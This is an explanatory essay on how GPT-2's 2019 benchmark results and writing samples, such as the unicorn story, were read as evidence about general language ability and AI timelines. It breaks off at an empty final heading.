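# How GPT-2 was read in 2019 as evidence about general language ability

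## What GPT-2 was, and how language AI stood before it

GPT-2 is a computer program that predicts and writes text. OpenAI, an artificial-intelligence laboratory in San Francisco, announced it on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, gave the technical account. OpenAI had trained the program only to predict the next word of text from the web, but it could continue a prompt for a page or more. It also showed some ability to translate, summarise and answer questions without having been trained for those tasks. Some readers took this as a sign that predicting text might lead to general intelligence. Others saw fluent imitation, and most did not change their forecasts of human-level AI. Their disagreement depends on a few technical ideas and on how little such programs could do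 in 2018.

### Predicting the next word

A language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", which is more likely to continue with "blue", "green" or "clear" than with "refrigerator". To use invented figures, a model might give "blue" 30 per cent, "clear" 20 and "green" 10, and spread the other 40 over the rest of its vocabulary. To generate text, a program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

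The simplest language models work by counting. To estimate how often "blue" follows a given phrase, they count how often the phrase appears in a large body of text and how often "blue" comes next. This fails for long phrases because people keep writing new sentences, so even the whole web contains too few repetitions to count. Counting models therefore look back only a few words. Jurafsky and Martin print a sentence from a model that looks back two words and takes its counts from Jane Austen. Any three words in a row sound like Austen, but the sentence is meaningless; part of it reads "with a smile of associating and now and then I bowed".

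A neural network replaces the table of counts with a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training, a program compares the network's probabilities with the word that really came next, then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that word more probable. It repeats this over the whole body of text. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. (GPT-2 works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, 50,257 of them in all. "Word" will do for both here.)

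GPT-2 uses a type of network called the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. Earlier recurrent networks processed a text one word at a time and carried a running summary forward, so information from far back had to pass through many steps and could be lost. A transformer links positions in the text directly, however far apart they are, and computes how much weight each should have for the others. In GPT-2, each word can draw only on the words before it. Training can process the words in parallel, so it takes much less time.

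The standard score for a language model is its perplexity on text it was not trained on. For a text of N words, perplexity is the Nth root of 1 divided by the product of the probabilities the model gave to each word in the text (Singh, 2023, *Natural Language Processing*, course slides).

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_N}\right)^{1/N}$$

Suppose a text has three words, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 as each came up. The product is 1/64, its inverse is 64, and the cube root of 64 is 4. This is the model's perplexity on the text, and it means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity is better. *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0*, a set of notes, works out two boundary cases. Perplexity is 1 if the model gives every actual word a probability of 1,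 and V if it spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V words.

Perplexities are comparable only when the text and the units are the same, and they measure only prediction. Jurafsky and Martin class perplexity as an "intrinsic" measure and hold that only a trial in a real application shows whether an improvement in the model helps with the task. GPT-2 was interesting because of a separate question, whether better prediction brings other abilities with it.

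### Language AI in 2018

Most language software of the time learned from labelled examples, such as film reviews that someone had marked as favourable or hostile, or questions paired with their answers. Labelling takes human time, while raw text is abundant. The advances of 2018 came from pre-training, which means training a network on raw text first and then on the labelled task.

In February of that year, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) presented ELMo in *Deep contextualized word representations*. They trained a language model on about 30 million sentences, froze its parameters, and fed its internal numbers as extra input into systems that researchers had built for individual tasks. Results improved on all six tasks tested. The error rate fell by about 6 per cent on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and by about 25 per cent on finding answers in Wikipedia passages.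 Each system still needed its own labelled data, with some 550,000 sentence pairs for the first of these two tasks and over 100,000 questions for the second.

OpenAI's first GPT did away with the separate systems. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, trained a transformer to predict the next word in more than 7,000 unpublished books. They then fine-tuned it by adding a small output layer and training the whole network further on labelled examples of one task. To teach it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they joined the two sentences with a separator symbol and trained the network to produce the right label. The method set records on 9 of 12 datasets. When they skipped the pre-training and used only labelled examples, the average score across eight tasks fell from 74.7 to 59.9, so what the network learned from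 predicting words in novels helped it with quite different tasks.

Google's BERT followed in October. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) changed the training task by masking some of the words in a passage and having the network fill the gaps from the words on both sides. This suits analysing a finished text better than writing a new one. With 340 million parameters, BERT set records on eleven tasks. It too needed a separate fine-tuned copy for each task, with between 2,500 and 392,000 labelled examples on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Fine-tuning took at most an hour on a single unit of Google's specialised hardware. The main expense was labelling the examples, and where there were few of them the gains could vanish. On one dataset with 2,490 examples, the first GPT reached 56 per cent accuracy, below the 61.7 per cent of a system built on an older kind of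 network.

All these systems were therefore specialists once they were in use. Radford, Wu and colleagues called them "narrow experts" and criticized them for being sensitive to small changes in the input or the task. Researchers had tried training one network on many tasks at once, but the two most ambitious attempts had covered only 10 and 17 combinations of dataset and objective, and creating hundreds more by hand seemed impractical.

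Programs that wrote text were in a worse state. In November 2018, Cho, Zhang and colleagues observed in *Towards Coherent and Cohesive Long-form Text Generation* that neural models could produce sentences that passed for human ones when read singly, but that the passage as a whole was "neither coherent nor cohesive". Neighbouring sentences did not fit together, the paragraph did not make sense as a whole, and readers could easily tell it from human writing. Cho and colleagues proposed training two more networks, one to score the fit between neighbouring sentences and one to score the paragraph, and using the scores as rewards for the writing program. They tried this on hotel and restaurant reviews. They had some reason to emphasise the problem because they were proposing a solution, and they worked with recurrent networks rather than transformers, so their description fits the common tools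 of 2018 better than the best that anyone could have built. Still, it gives a fair idea of what a reader in early 2019 would have expected from a machine asked for several paragraphs on an arbitrary subject.

Near the end of their 2018 paper on the first GPT, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues tested the model on a few tasks before any fine-tuning, a condition now known as zero-shot. To have the model judge whether a film review was favourable, they added the word "very" to the end of the review and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative". Performance on these makeshift tests rose steadily as pre-training went on. They hypothesised that the model learned to do parts of these tasks because doing them helps to predict text. This idea was part of a side analysis in support of fine-tuning in the 2018 paper, but it became the main claim of the GPT-2 work.

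### What GPT-2 added

The largest change from GPT to GPT-2 was size. OpenAI described GPT-2 as "a direct scale-up of GPT", with more than ten times the parameters and data.

| | First GPT | BERT (large version) | GPT-2 (largest version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 2018 | October 2018 | February 2019 |
| Parameters | 117 million | 340 million | 1.5 billion |
| Training text | Over 7,000 books | Books and English Wikipedia, 3.3 billion words | 8 million web pages, 40 GB |
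| What it learned to predict | The next word | Masked words, and whether one sentence follows another in a text | The next word |
| Main way of applying it to a task | Fine-tuning on labelled examples | Fine-tuning on labelled examples | A prompt, with no further training |

GPT-2 was trained with the same objective as the first GPT in its pre-training, one that language models had used for decades. The network's design hardly changed either. Radford, Wu and colleagues rearranged some internal steps, enlarged the vocabulary, and doubled the length of text the model could consider, from 512 tokens to 1,024. They also trained three smaller versions, with 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. The smallest matched the first GPT in size, and the next matched the large BERT. Training all four versions on the same text made it possible to see the effect of size.

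GPT-2's other real departure from earlier language models was its training text. Earlier models had mostly learned from one kind of writing, such as news, Wikipedia or fiction. For GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages linked from the discussion site Reddit, keeping only links that had earned at least three points from other users, as a rough sign that somebody had found the page worthwhile. It excluded links posted after December 2017 and removed Wikipedia because many tests draw on it. OpenAI wanted varied text because people on the web often perform small tasks in passing, such as quoting a French sentence and then translating it into English, or asking a question and answering it. A model that predicts such pages well must to some degree predict the translation or the answer. Radford, Wu and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would begin to learn the tasks for this reason alone,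 without labelled examples.

GPT-2 set records on most tests of pure prediction but scored far below specialised systems on jobs such as summarising. OpenAI at first released only a much smaller version because it feared misuse. In the argument that followed, the lack of a new idea mattered as much as any score. A reader could conclude that OpenAI had discovered nothing about intelligence, since it had only made an existing program bigger. Another reader could find this alarming or exciting, because it meant that a company could improve such programs by spending more money to enlarge them.

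### Timelines, updates and three separate questions

People who think about the long-run effects of AI often speak of their "timelines". *AI Timelines*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion takes place, uses the term for how long it will be until AI reaches various milestones, including human-level AI. It distinguishes this from "takeoff speed", which is how fast things move once human-level AI exists. A person's timeline is best understood as a range of years with a probability for each, since hardly anyone claims to know the date. It also depends on the milestone. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, considered an AI system that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In the first post of her Substack, Helen Toner mentions another piece from that year that took 8,500 words to defend the claim that advanced AI had a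 better than 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036, which suggests that before GPT-2 even a one-in-ten chance within twenty years needed a long defence.

Updating a timeline means changing it in response to evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2040, which is odds of 1 to 4. She then learns of a result that she thinks is twice as likely if AI will arrive by 2040 as if it won't. Her odds double to 2 to 4, and her probability rises to one in three. If she thought the result was equally likely in both cases, she should stay at 20 per cent. Someone could therefore be astonished by GPT-2's prose and leave their forecast unchanged without contradicting themselves.

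Readers in 2019 often conflated three questions: how good GPT-2 was, whether its method could reach general ability, and how soon human-level AI would come. Samples and test scores were direct evidence of how good the model was, but much weaker evidence about the method, which might keep improving with size even if the current model was weak, or be near its limit even if the model was strong. Judging the method required looking at the trend across model sizes and having some argument about what predicting text well would ultimately require. Predicting dates required still more. Even a reader who was sure that larger models would reach general ability had to estimate how much larger they needed to be, what they would cost, and how soon anyone would pay for them. A reader who thought the method hopeless might still expect human-level AI early, by some other route.

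In its February 2019 announcement, OpenAI stated a fairly narrow expectation about how its method would perform on language tasks. It hypothesized that tasks such as translation and question answering are part of general language modelling, so performance on them should rise further with more computing power and data. OpenAI did not forecast human-level AI in the announcement.

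## The OpenAI paper: what the zero-shot tests showed

In their GPT-2 paper, Radford and colleagues argued formally that a program that predicts text should also learn the tasks that text demonstrates. They then tested GPT-2 zero-shot to see how well it had learned them. The larger versions did better than the smaller ones on nearly every test.

### From predicting text to performing tasks

Learning a single task means estimating p(output | input), for example the probability of each possible French sentence given an English one. A general system needs more than the input, because the same English sentence might call for a translation, a summary or a reply. It has to estimate

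$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task})$$

Engineers had often built the task into the system, for instance by giving each task its own components. In 2018 McCann, Keskar and colleagues instead wrote the task out as text, and trained a single network on labelled examples of many tasks in this format. A translation example becomes one sequence, with an instruction to translate into French, the English text, and then the French text. A reading test becomes an instruction to answer the question, followed by a document, a question and an answer.

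Radford and colleagues argued that a language model could in principle learn the same tasks without anyone marking which part of the sequence is the answer. A language model treats a text x, made of words s₁ to sₙ, as a series of next-word predictions:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

Training penalises the model at each word by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that word, so a confident mistake brings a large penalty. Training on a labelled task applies the same penalty but counts it only over the output, which in the translation example is the French text. Suppose a model gave every word its true probability, meaning how often the word really follows that context. No other model could have a lower average penalty at any position, and so none could have a lower total over the French words, which means the best possible predictor of such sequences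 would also be the best possible translator of them.

This claim is about an ideal model, and real training might not come close to it. Radford and colleagues acknowledged this. In their preliminary experiments on tidy sequences of this kind, large enough language models learned to perform several tasks, but much more slowly than models trained with ordinary supervision.

Web pages are much messier, since they demonstrate tasks in passing and seldom label them. Radford and colleagues found French phrases in their English training text. In one example, a man named Burr says he hates the word "perfume" and finds it somewhat better in French, as "parfum". Another page translates "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement" as "Patented without government warranty". A news item quotes a Tory candidate's "Mentez mentez, il en restera toujours quelque chose" and translates it as "Lie lie and something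 will always remain."

The passages come from WebText, a set of web pages that OpenAI gathered through Reddit, starting from 45 million links. Common Crawl, a much larger archive of web pages, was already available, but many of its pages are unintelligible. Trinh and Le had dealt with this in 2018 by keeping only the pages most similar to the test they wanted their model to pass. Radford and colleagues rejected that method because they did not want to assume which tasks their model would face. Their zero-shot scores are more informative as a result, since nobody had chosen the training text to suit the tests.

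Even an ideal predictor of web text would have limits. It would reproduce what people write, so where web pages usually get an answer wrong, its most probable answer would be wrong as well. It would also get no practice at tasks that web pages never demonstrate. (Ilya Sutskever, one of GPT-2's developers, later made a much broader claim for perfect prediction.)

### Predicting missing words

Radford and colleagues first tested how well GPT-2 predicted text from eight other existing datasets, and it set records on seven. The table gives some of the scores by model size, with the human levels from OpenAI's announcement. Accuracies are percentages.

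| Test | Previous record | 117 million parameters | 345 million | 762 million | 1.5 billion | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, perplexity (lower is better) | 99.8 | 35.13 | 15.60 | 10.87 | 8.63 | about 1–2 |
| LAMBADA, accuracy | 59.23 | 45.99 | 55.48 | 60.12 | 63.24 | over 95 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns, accuracy | 85.7 | 87.65 | 92.35 | 93.45 | 93.30 | 96 |
| Children's Book Test, named entities, accuracy | 82.3 | 83.4 | 87.1 | 88.0 | 89.05 | 92 |
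| Penn Treebank, perplexity | 46.54 | 65.85 | 47.33 | 40.31 | 35.76 | unknown |
| WikiText-103, perplexity | 18.3 | 37.50 | 26.37 | 22.05 | 17.48 | unknown |
| One Billion Word, perplexity | 21.8 | 75.20 | 55.72 | 44.58 | 42.16 | not listed |

LAMBADA is the most interesting of these, because it requires a model to use a whole passage rather than the last few words. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, took passages from unpublished novels and asked people to guess the final word. They kept a passage only if two people in a row got the word right after reading all of it, and if nobody could get it from the last sentence alone. About one passage in 25 met both conditions. In one of them, a woman tells a man that she has already focused and he only has to click the shutter. In the last sentence he throws his cigarette away and takes the camera, and "camera" is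 the word to be guessed. None of the language models they tested got more than 1 per cent of the passages right.

GPT-2 reduced the perplexity from 99.8 to 8.63, roughly the difference between choosing among a hundred equally likely words and choosing among nine. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Radford and colleagues used a version of the dataset without the usual preprocessing, but formatting seems unlikely to explain most of such a large drop.

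GPT-2 beat the previous accuracy record only with the help of a filter. Unaided, it named the right word in 52.66 per cent of passages, against 19 per cent for the best earlier language model. Most of its errors were words that could have continued the sentence but not ended it. Radford and colleagues therefore added a stop-word filter, which blocks very common words such as "the", and accuracy rose to 63.24 per cent. The previous record of 59.23 per cent belonged to a system with a different kind of help, which could answer only with words that appeared in the passage. This restriction made the task much easier, because Paperno and colleagues had found the answer somewhere in the passage more than 80 per cent of the time.

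The Children's Book Test removes a word from a sentence in a children's story and offers ten candidates. Radford and colleagues put each candidate into the gap, had the model compute the probability of the candidate and the rest of the sentence, and chose the candidate with the highest probability. GPT-2 came within three percentage points of people on both common nouns and names, and even the smallest of the four models beat the old records. The test is easier than LAMBADA. Paperno and colleagues pointed out that when people could guess the missing word in the Children's Book Test from the whole excerpt, they could often guess it from the last sentence alone.

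GPT-2 clearly failed only one of the prediction tests, on the One Billion Word dataset. The dataset's makers had shuffled its sentences, so a model could not use earlier sentences to predict later ones. A few of GPT-2's successes were also less decisive than they look. Many of the datasets contain odd formatting, such as punctuation split off from its word, and Radford and colleagues wrote programs to undo it before testing. This improved GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points. GPT-2 beat the previous record on WikiText-103 by less than one point, so that result probably depended on the reformatting.

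### Winograd schemas

A Winograd schema tests whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. In the standard example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large. Changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase instead of the trophy. The test uses one version of each pair, so guessing gives 50 per cent, and people score around 95 per cent, according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022). When Hector Levesque proposed the test in 2010, it seemed reasonable to think a machine would need common sense to pass it.

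Radford and colleagues scored GPT-2 on the Winograd Schema Challenge by checking whether it assigned a higher probability to the correct reading of an ambiguous pronoun. It got 193 of the 273 items right, or 70.70 per cent, compared with 174, or 63.7 per cent, for the previous record. With so few items, the margin of error was about five points either way, so the result was well above chance, but the exact size of the advance was uncertain.

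Radford and colleagues referred readers to *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018), in which Trichelair, Emami and colleagues ask whether higher scores on such tests represent genuine progress towards common sense. They found that simple word associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273 items. In one, a tree has crashed through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People often write about repairing roofs and hardly ever about repairing trees, so a program can get the answer without following the story. These items can't account for GPT-2's whole score, because even if it got all 37 right, it must also have solved 156 of the other 236, or 66 per cent.

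By November 2019, a system fine-tuned on problems of this type had scored 90.1 per cent on the same 273 items. Kocijan and colleagues, some of whom had helped to create the challenge, concluded from such results that solving the schemas was not a good indicator of common sense after all. If so, GPT-2's scores of 70.70 per cent overall and 66 per cent on the harder items, and the gap between its overall score and the human score, are weak evidence of how much common sense it had or lacked.

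### Prompting the model to do a task

The other tests are more directly relevant to the multitask argument because GPT-2 had to produce something other than a missing word. Nobody had trained it on these tasks, so Radford and colleagues had to find text that would make the desired output a likely continuation.

To test summarising, Radford and colleagues gave GPT-2 a news article from CNN or the Daily Mail with "TL;DR:" added at the end. "TL;DR" stands for "too long; didn't read", and people online often put it before a one-line summary of a long post. They let the model write 100 tokens, kept the first three sentences, and compared these with a human summary using ROUGE, a set of scores for how many words and phrases two texts share.

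On summarisation, GPT-2's average ROUGE score was 21.40. Three sentences picked at random from each article scored 20.98, the first three sentences scored 31.55, and the best specialised system scored 32.75. On the version of ROUGE that counts matching pairs of adjacent words, GPT-2 did slightly worse than the random sentences. Its output read like summaries but muddled details, such as how many cars were in a crash or whether a logo was on a hat or a shirt. In one sample, a submarine "can dive to 984 feet" and is also "capable of diving to the bottom of the ocean".

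When Radford and colleagues left out "TL;DR:", the score fell by 6.4 points, from 21.40 to 15.03. GPT-2 had evidently learned from web pages that summaries follow those characters, as the multitask argument predicts, but it wrote them poorly. A reader could reasonably take the drop as support for the argument while concluding from the score of 21.40 that the approach still produced weak results.

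For translation, the prompt contained several English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French version, and then a final English sentence and an equals sign. Radford and colleagues counted this as zero-shot because the model had no training on the task, but researchers would now call it few-shot because the prompt contains worked examples. The measure was BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of words it shares with a human one. GPT-2 scored 5 from English into French, slightly worse than translating word by word with an automatically built dictionary. It scored 11.5 from French into English, which beat several earlier systems that had learned without translated examples, but the best such system scored 33.5.

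The samples show why GPT-2 did better when translating into English. One French sentence means that a free hernia operation will allow a man to work again. GPT-2 translated it as "the operation gratuity he had been promised would not allow him to travel". Apart from the odd "gratuity", this is normal English, but it reverses the meaning of the original. Even these scores are surprising, because GPT-2 had seen so little French. OpenAI had filtered out pages in other languages, and a language detector found only about 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes of WebText, roughly one part in 4,000. That was about 500 times less French than researchers commonly used to train systems to translate without example translations.

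GPT-2's best result of this kind was in reading comprehension, on *CoQA* (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018), a collection of conversations in which one person asks questions about a passage and another answers. Many of the questions, such as "Why?", make sense only in light of earlier ones. Answers are scored by F1, the harmonic mean of two fractions: the fraction of the answer's words that match the reference answer, and the fraction of the reference's words that the answer includes. If the reference is "Sweden" and the program answers "in Sweden", the fractions are one half and one, and F1 is 67 out of 100.

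Given the passage, the conversation so far and the prompt "A:", GPT-2 scored 55. People score about 89. GPT-2 matched or beat three of the simpler systems that Reddy and colleagues had trained on their 127,000 questions, which scored 27.5, 45.4 and 54.7. Another of their systems, which combined two methods, reached 66.2. But specialised systems were already far ahead. One that used BERT was close to the human level in February 2019, and by September *Technical report on Conversational Question Answering* (2019) reported a score of 90.7 for a combination of trained networks, slightly above the human score.

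GPT-2's answers also suggested that it was partly relying on shortcuts. Radford and colleagues noticed that it often answered "who" questions with a name from the passage. After a passage about a woman and her dog in Sweden, GPT-2 was asked where she lived and answered "Stockholm", a sensible guess about a Swede but not what the passage said. After an account of the 2008 Olympic torch relay, it was asked whether any mountains had been climbed. People answered "yes", but GPT-2 answered "Everest", which scores zero on F1 even though it shows that GPT-2 had found the relevant part of the text.

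In the last test, GPT-2 had to answer factual questions from what its parameters had retained, with no passage to consult. On Natural Questions, it gave exactly the right answer 4.1 per cent of the time, while systems that could search for relevant documents were right 30 to 50 per cent of the time. The smallest version of GPT-2 did no better than a rule that gives the most common answer for each type of question, which is right at most 1 per cent of the time. Alec Radford tried 100 of the questions under the same conditions and got 14 right, so the test is hard for an unaided person too.

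GPT-2's confidence was a useful guide to its accuracy. On the 1 per cent of questions where it gave its answer the highest probability, it was right 63.1 per cent of the time. It correctly named the author of *The Origin of Species* and the founder of the Ubuntu project, but it wrongly named California as the largest American state by area and Montana as the state on Montana's western border.

### What changed with size

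Radford and colleagues claimed that performance improved "in a log-linear fashion across tasks" as the models grew. In a log-linear trend, each doubling of the parameters adds the same number of points to a score. This would be encouraging for anyone planning larger models, although each further gain would require twice as many additional parameters as the last.

The published scores support steady improvement better than they support that exact form. Six of the seven rows in the table improve at every step in size. The exception is common nouns in the Children's Book Test, where the largest model did marginally worse than the one half its size. But on LAMBADA, accuracy rose by about 6 points per doubling between the two smallest models, 4 between the middle two, and 3 between the largest two. Accuracy gains must eventually slow because scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, but perplexity has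 no such ceiling and its proportional improvements shrank too. Radford and colleagues acknowledged that their results were much noisier across tasks than those of an earlier study of how various kinds of neural network improve with size and data, but they thought the trends were similar.

OpenAI also found that all four models underfit WebText, meaning they had not yet captured all the regularities in their training data. One sign was that perplexity on held-out pages was still falling when training stopped, so longer training would have helped. The other was that each model did about equally well on training pages and held-out pages, and both results improved together as the models grew. A model with more parameters than it needed would have started to memorize individual training pages and done much better on those than on new ones.

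Because GPT-2 underfit its training data, longer training or a larger model could still improve its predictions on the same data. This did not guarantee that better prediction would keep improving translation or summaries. Readers who expected it to were relying on the pattern in the task scores.

### Checking for copied text

GPT-2 was trained on so many web pages that they might have included the test answers. Radford and colleagues checked for this by looking for 8-grams, runs of eight words, that occurred in both a test and WebText. For the common prediction datasets, an average of 3.2 per cent of the test's 8-grams also appeared in WebText. The datasets' own official training sections overlapped with their tests more, by 5.9 per cent on average, so earlier record-holders trained on those sections had, if anything, more opportunity to copy.

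On LAMBADA, Radford and colleagues removed every passage with any overlap with WebText and scored GPT-2 again. Perplexity went from 8.6 to 8.7 and accuracy from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent. Ten Winograd schemas shared an 8-gram with WebText, but only one appeared there in a context that gave away the answer. For CoQA, about 15 per cent of the news passages were in WebText, which raised the overall score by 1 point at most. The questions and answers could not have been in WebText, because they were released after OpenAI's cutoff date for links. One of the books in the Children's Book Test's test set, *The Jungle Book*, was in WebText, so they reported results on a different portion of the test.

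GPT-2 memorised some of its training text. Given the first sentence and a half of Lincoln's Gettysburg Address, which appears about 40 times in WebText, it could reproduce the speech. But when it continued ordinary articles, its text overlapped less with the training pages than the real continuations did. Most samples had an overlap of under 1 per cent, compared with a median of 2.6 per cent for the real continuations.

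The check is good evidence against word-for-word copying but weaker evidence against subtler copying, since a paraphrase of a test question would share few eight-word sequences with the original. Radford and colleagues recommended better methods for finding near-duplicates. The check also doesn't settle whether GPT-2 understood anything, because a model can produce new sentences by recombining familiar patterns of wording. Many sceptics thought GPT-2 was doing this.

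### The level of the scores and their trend

GPT-2 scored low on tasks other than predicting text. Its summaries were about as good as random sentences, its French translations were worse than word-by-word dictionary substitution, and it answered only 4 of every 100 factual questions correctly. Radford and colleagues acknowledged that for practical purposes, "the zero-shot performance of GPT-2 is still far from use-able", and they thought there were undoubtedly many practical tasks on which it would do no better than chance. They also pointed out that they had not yet tried fine-tuning it, so the scores showed how it performed with only a prompt rather than the best performance it could reach.

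Low scores on tests like these did not last. Within the year, fine-tuned systems passed 90 on Winograd schemas and CoQA. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that 29 of 60 language-model tests in current use had become largely saturated, meaning that the leading models' scores are too close for the test to distinguish between them. The paper adds that models have not always mastered the task when a test is saturated.

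Someone who wanted to know whether the method worked could find the same results impressive because of the trend across the four models. All four had the same network design and training text, and none had been taught to translate or answer questions. Yet the smallest model could not beat a trivial rule on factual questions, while the largest answered 5.3 times as many correctly as the smallest. On this view, the 4.1 per cent score matters mainly as a sign that an ability had begun to appear with size alone.

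The two readings are compatible, because a score can be both low and rising. They lead to different expectations only when a reader judges how far the scores will keep rising, and the evidence for that was thin. It came from four models, the largest about thirteen times the size of the smallest, and the gains were already shrinking on some tests. Extending the series required a larger model, and OpenAI did not publish the next big step, GPT-3, until 2020.

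## The unicorn story and other samples: fluent text as evidence

OpenAI published samples of GPT-2's writing alongside the test scores, and the samples drew much of the attention. Within five days, the Seattle Review of Books called them "kind of stunning" in *AI is too good at writing* (2019). In October, RStudio's *Innocent unicorns considered harmful?* (2019), a guide for programmers, gave two main reasons for the stir over GPT-2, starting with the quality of the samples. Both articles quoted GPT-2's news story about talking unicorns.

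### The unicorn story

A person wrote the first two sentences of the unicorn story, in which a scientist finds a herd of unicorns in a remote valley in the Andes and the unicorns speak perfect English. GPT-2 wrote the nine paragraphs that follow. Its continuation calls the animals "Ovid's Unicorn" and introduces an invented evolutionary biologist, Dr Jorge Pérez from the University of La Paz, who finds the herd while exploring the valley with companions. Pérez thinks the unicorns may have come from Argentina. He takes their English as a sign of evolution, "or at least a change in social organization", and suggests that only DNA could settle where they came from.

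The unicorn sample has the usual form of a newspaper science story, with a named expert, a scene, some speculation and a caution at the end. Pérez remains the same person and unicorns remain the subject through the last paragraph. Programs from 2018 commonly failed to stay this consistent when asked for more than a few sentences.

The story also contradicts itself. The animals have a "distinctive horn" in the first sentence and are "four-horned" in the second. The unicorns are new to science, yet the mystery surrounding them is almost two centuries old. Their ancestors are first a lost race of people who lived in the region before humans arrived, and later a lost race of aliens. Another theory is that the first unicorns came from a meeting between a human and a unicorn. The grammar is fine and most sentences follow naturally from the one before, so a reader has to remember one statement while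 reading another to notice the problems.

### How OpenAI made and chose the samples

A language model supplies only probabilities, so a program also needs a rule for picking words. OpenAI used top-k sampling with k set to 40. At each step the program keeps the 40 most probable tokens, discards the other 50,217, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and picks a token at random using them. With k set to 3, the Walden Pond figures of 30 per cent for "blue", 20 for "clear" and 10 for "green" become 50, 33 and 17, and "refrigerator" can't appear.

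The rule matters because mistakes accumulate. If each word picked had a 1 per cent chance of being absurd, only about 8 per cent of 250-word passages would contain no absurd words. An absurd word can also affect later ones, because the model predicts each word from the text before it. Excluding improbable words makes a long passage much more likely to stay coherent, so the samples show what GPT-2 could do with this rule rather than what its raw probabilities would produce.

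OpenAI generated ten continuations of the unicorn prompt and picked one to print, according to a caption in the technical paper. If GPT-2 wrote something this good only one time in ten, a batch of ten would still include at least one such story 65 per cent of the time. The printed story therefore shows that GPT-2 could write this well, but not how often it did.

In its announcement, OpenAI reported that a good sample took "a few tries", and that on subjects common in the training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, GPT-2 produced something reasonable about half the time. On technical or obscure subjects it could do badly. OpenAI also listed typical failures, including repetition, sudden changes of topic and fires burning under water. In a footnote, it admitted choosing the samples by hand, which it called "meta-cherry-picking", but said it believed they were "not too unrepresentative". Outsiders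 could not check this at the time because OpenAI had withheld the full model.

The technical paper did include samples that nobody had hand-picked. OpenAI took random articles from web pages it had kept out of the training text, gave the opening of each to the smallest and largest models, and printed both continuations. After a passage on Muslim Spain, the smallest model placed the Spanish Empire in the ninth century BC and mentioned a King Alfred II of Sweden. The largest model wrote about the Christian reconquest and correctly dated its end to 1492, but it also wrote that a Ferdinand IX won the Battle of Poitiers in 1189. After a passage on soldiers in the American Civil War, the largest model wrote of one man, "Sentenced to be shot for desertion, he remained on active duty." It then introduced a captain who was born in 1829 "during the Revolution", joined the army in 1836, and later earned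 promotion to second lieutenant, a rank below captain.

These passages are better evidence of what GPT-2 usually wrote than the unicorn story is. The largest model kept to its subject and genre more reliably than the smallest, but it still got dates, ranks and the order of events wrong.

### Constantin's reading

Sarah Constantin's essay *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019) discusses what readers can infer from the samples. When Constantin skimmed them, they all looked normal, and she wouldn't have guessed that a machine had written any of them. The unicorn story read like a real press release, and an essay on the Civil War read like the work of a C student.

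When she read closely, she found mistakes in one sample after another. She noticed the unicorns' four horns, and that Ovid, a Roman poet, has nothing to do with a horn. In a continuation of *The Lord of the Rings*, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk in the same sentence. In a story about bringing back John F. Kennedy, scientists look for brain tissue in his upper chest, and a human brain measures about one and a half cubic centimetres, roughly a thousandth of its real size. A made-up statement about GPT-2 itself contains a subtler mistake. One sentence describes a system that needs no training data for specific tasks. The next begins with "That is", as if to restate the point, but describes a system with no explicit rules for producing text.

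Some of Constantin's acquaintances could find nothing wrong even when she asked them to look for flaws. She noticed that she also missed errors when she wasn't concentrating. The passage on Spanish history interested her, and she found it obviously absurd, but a passage about Pac-Man bored her and seemed unobjectionable. It was about as wrong as the Spanish one. GPT-2 had given the ghosts projectiles and told the player to press the space bar to open the doors of a safe house, though the arcade game has neither.

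Constantin concluded that OpenAI had "achieved the ability to pass the Turing test against humans on autopilot". (In a Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.) Her claim was as much about people as about GPT-2. She drew on *Better Babblers*, an essay in which the economist Robin Hanson argues that much human talk relies on knowing which words tend to go together. Hanson's students could use the right terms, but most got an exam question wrong if the correct answer differed from the one the words suggested. Constantin had noticed something similar in job interviews. All the applicants seemed bright to her in conversation, but the vast majority could not solve a simple maths problem.

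The samples support Constantin's claim about reading better than her claim about talking. If people miss absurdities when they skim, they aren't checking much for sense. That doesn't show that they talk by association, because someone can read carelessly and still speak from a consistent picture of the world. Her readers raised similar objections. When she compared GPT-2's output to the average post on Medium, a blogging site, one reader asked for examples because they rarely saw such incoherence online. Others said they could usually tell from casual conversation how clever someone was, and Constantin conceded that she had probably overestimated how universal her own experience was.

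### What a skim can test

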